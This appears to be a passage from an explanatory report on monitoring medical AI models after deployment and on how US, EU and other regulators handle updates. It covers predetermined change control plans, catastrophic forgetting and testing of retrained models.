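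The 2022 study proposes a monitoring method that accounts for treatment. It keeps a running total of the differences between predicted and actual outcomes and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Chance errors tend to cancel out, but small errors in the same direction add up. The study used the method to detect worsening predictions of nausea and vomiting after surgery during the COVID-19 pandemic, an example of data shift.

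*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that people monitoring a model must first decide which causal effect to measure. That choice determines whether ordinary hospital records are enough or a deliberate intervention is needed. For example, a hospital could hide the model's predictions for a random group of patients and compare their outcomes with those of other patients. This would give clearer evidence, but clinicians would be reluctant to hide a warning that might prevent serious harm.

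Many hospitals lack such a system, and according to Davis and colleagues, model maintenance has long relied on user complaints. They recommend relying on complaints only as a last resort, because patients may be harmed before anyone notices a problem. When a model is released in numbered versions, rerunning the stored cases before each release avoids most of these difficulties, because the outcomes are already known and the new version did not influence them.

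## What do regulators require of models that change?

Regulators in the United States and the European Union expect most medical AI models to stay the same after approval. Manufacturers generally have to apply again before making a major change, unless the regulator has already approved a plan for that change. The US guidance on these plans does not mention catastrophic forgetting, but some of the tests it recommends could detect it.

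### Approving changes in advance

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In December 2022, Congress created an exception by adding section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. The section allows the FDA to authorise an optional predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

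The FDA describes what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. Both versions recommend the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
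- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass criteria in advance, and the manufacturer must agree not to release an update that fails them.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan is. A manufacturer that departs from its plan could make the device illegal to sell.

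The 2024 text gives hypothetical examples of what a plan can and can't cover.

| Device | Update the plan covers | Update that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use with more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with heat-sensing cameras |
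| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting pneumothorax as well |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients at particular hospitals | The same retraining, but judged against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The manufacturer tests each planned update and keeps the records. The FDA does not review the test results before the update, and it does not intend to reassess the update when the manufacturer later applies for something else. Patients' protection therefore depends heavily on the tests in the original plan.

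### Would the recommended tests detect forgetting?

The 2024 guidance calls for manufacturers to compare each updated device with "both the original device" and "the last modified version of the device". This should help prevent the build-up of small losses that Feng and colleagues simulated.

However, comparing versions reveals forgetting only if the test includes earlier patients. The retention measure requires a test on earlier versions' data, but the guidance does not specifically ask for one. It asks how "older data will be complemented or replaced by newer data" so that results reflect current patients and care. If the developer of the Maryland pneumothorax model had replaced the Maryland test X-rays with Boston ones, the comparison would have missed the drop in performance on Maryland X-rays.

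Other parts of the guidance make this mistake less likely. Test data should represent all the patients the device is intended for, so the test should include Maryland patients for as long as hospitals there use the model. The guidance also covers differences between sites and scanners, and groups at high risk. A manufacturer that followed this advice would probably have the cases needed to detect forgetting, but would have to compare the old and new scores for each hospital separately.

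In the feeding-tube example, the manufacturer finds that performance on the new X-ray machines is equivalent to performance on the machines already supported. If it measured both with the updated model, forgetting on the older machines would make the test easier to pass, because the new machines would have a lower score to match. Comparing the model's performance on the older machines before and after the update would avoid this problem.

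In the guidance, the FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to an earlier version, and whether it will rerun past patients' data through the updated model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. Such reruns could identify patients whose disease the new version no longer detects, but the FDA presents them as a point to consider, not a requirement.

### A device updated under its plan

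Fibresolve software helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause, from CT scans. Its manufacturer, IMVARIA, developed a second version under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 archived cases in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, a study involving IMVARIA.

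Sensitivity rose from 41.0% with the first version to 44.6% with the second, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%, but these differences could be due to chance. The plan required the manufacturer to show that neither measure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more, so a smaller real loss could have passed. Only 83 of the patients had the disease, so a 10-point fall in sensitivity would have meant about eight more missed cases.

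This was the right kind of comparison for detecting forgetting, but the update carried little risk of it. IMVARIA kept the original network, trained a second one on the same development patients, and combined their predictions. The second network also used age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. When the lung measurement was missing, the system used only the original network.

### Few devices have a plan

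Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a PCCP. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports how many of those plans included each of four recommended elements:

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
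|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Some of the missing elements may appear in confidential documents, since manufacturers can withhold trade secrets from public summaries.

Public information is also limited in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 devices with plans and scored their public documentation out of 8. Scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or gave a threshold for data drift that would trigger retraining, so a hospital would struggle to tell from these documents whether the manufacturer checks for lost performance after an update.

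### Does any authorised device learn continuously?

There is no clear public evidence that any authorised AI device keeps learning while in use. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing adaptive medical AI, describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation. Citeline's *Califf Says US FDA's Role In Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Development Is 'Convener'* reports that the hundreds of AI products the FDA had approved used closed algorithms that could not change. There could be exceptions, especially since public descriptions of updates are brief.

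US rules do not forbid continuous learning. The FDA's guidance covers both automatic updates and those that involve human review or decisions. The agency says it will consider plans for automatic updates, but notes that they are more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit what the software can change. In a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff strongly encouraged manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

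The recommended tests also apply to automatic updates. A system could meet them by testing a background copy of its model before that copy replaces the live one, but not if it updates the live model directly after each patient.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

Medical AI in the EU comes under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Under the device regulation, a significant change can require a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. For all but the lowest-risk devices, this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the manufacturer's evidence.

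Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn after release, changes that its provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Under Recital 128, these can include automatic changes to the algorithm and its performance, provided that the original assessment covered them. Neither passage mentions forgetting or tests on earlier patients.

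*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define changes in advance. Device law also has no direct equivalent to the Act's concept of "substantial modification". A manufacturer might therefore specify a change in advance under the AI Act and still need a new assessment under device law.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to EU device law, which would narrow this gap. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, expect the proposal to be adopted in 2027 or 2028 if it passes. Like the US plans, the EU plans would cover only changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance.

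The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this moved their start date for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers rejected a proposal to stop the rules from applying directly to these devices. Instead, the Commission can limit particular duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details.

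### The United Kingdom, Canada and Norway

In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* describes them as a foundation for aligning the three countries' rules. The principles call for clearly defined changes that a manufacturer can verify, but they are not law.

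The Norwegian Directorate of Health's report on language models gives three causes of catastrophic forgetting: retraining all of a model's weights, training in sequence after losing access to old data, and fitting new data too closely. It suggests freezing important weights, rehearsing old data or adding separate layers for new tasks. The entry on forgetting does not set a test that an updated model must pass.

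### Models that hospitals build or retrain

A hospital in the EU can build a device for its own patients without the usual conformity assessment. Under current law, this exemption applies only if no equivalent commercial device is available and the hospital does not sell the device or transfer it to another organisation. The hospital is then responsible for checking the model and its updates, and no notified body reviews them.

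The proposed reform would let hospitals share these devices in some circumstances, such as when this serves patients' health, and keep using one for ten years after a commercial equivalent appears. Freyer and colleagues think this could help hospitals develop useful tools, but they warn that models could remain in routine use for years without outside checks. They also see a potential loophole, because a company could supply software that a hospital then puts into use under its own responsibility.

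If a hospital retrained a model it had shared, each of the other hospitals would need to test the new version on its own stored cases.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. Once the rules apply to medical devices, a hospital that retrains a commercial product could not avoid them just by keeping the retrained version in-house.

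In the United States, the FDA can regulate only software that meets the legal definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service explains that this definition excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, as long as the professionals can independently review the reasons behind each recommendation. The FDA reviews neither the first version nor the updates of excluded software, so a hospital that builds such software has to arrange its own tests. Developers can struggle to tell whether their software counts as a device.

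### Tighter control or easier updates?

Supporters of tighter control worry that an algorithm that keeps learning could change greatly after the regulator has reviewed it, a concern raised in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's adverse-event database cannot capture gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event. Kim (2026) goes further and argues that device law is the wrong framework for medical AI. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, an approach Kim considers incompatible with machine learning.

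Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release. Industry groups have opposed new rules specific to AI. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association points out that manufacturers must already monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products. These duties help with faults that users notice, but users can easily overlook catastrophic forgetting.

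The main argument against tighter control is that it can leave patients with outdated models. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device manufacturer Philips, say the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead companies to sell models that never change. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements unless manufacturers have well-designed PCCPs.

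Reports of retraining are rare, which fits this argument but does not show that regulation is the cause. PCCPs remove the need for some new applications, yet few manufacturers use them. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers to using PCCPs have not been identified. Making updates easier would not always produce better models, as the diabetes experiment by Bilionis and colleagues showed.

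PCCPs also can't cover every urgent change. A plan written before 2020 might have allowed a manufacturer to retrain a chest X-ray model on newer patients, but it could not have described adding COVID-19 to the diseases the model detects. The manufacturer would have had to file a new application just when hospitals most wanted the update and developers had the fewest cases to test it on.
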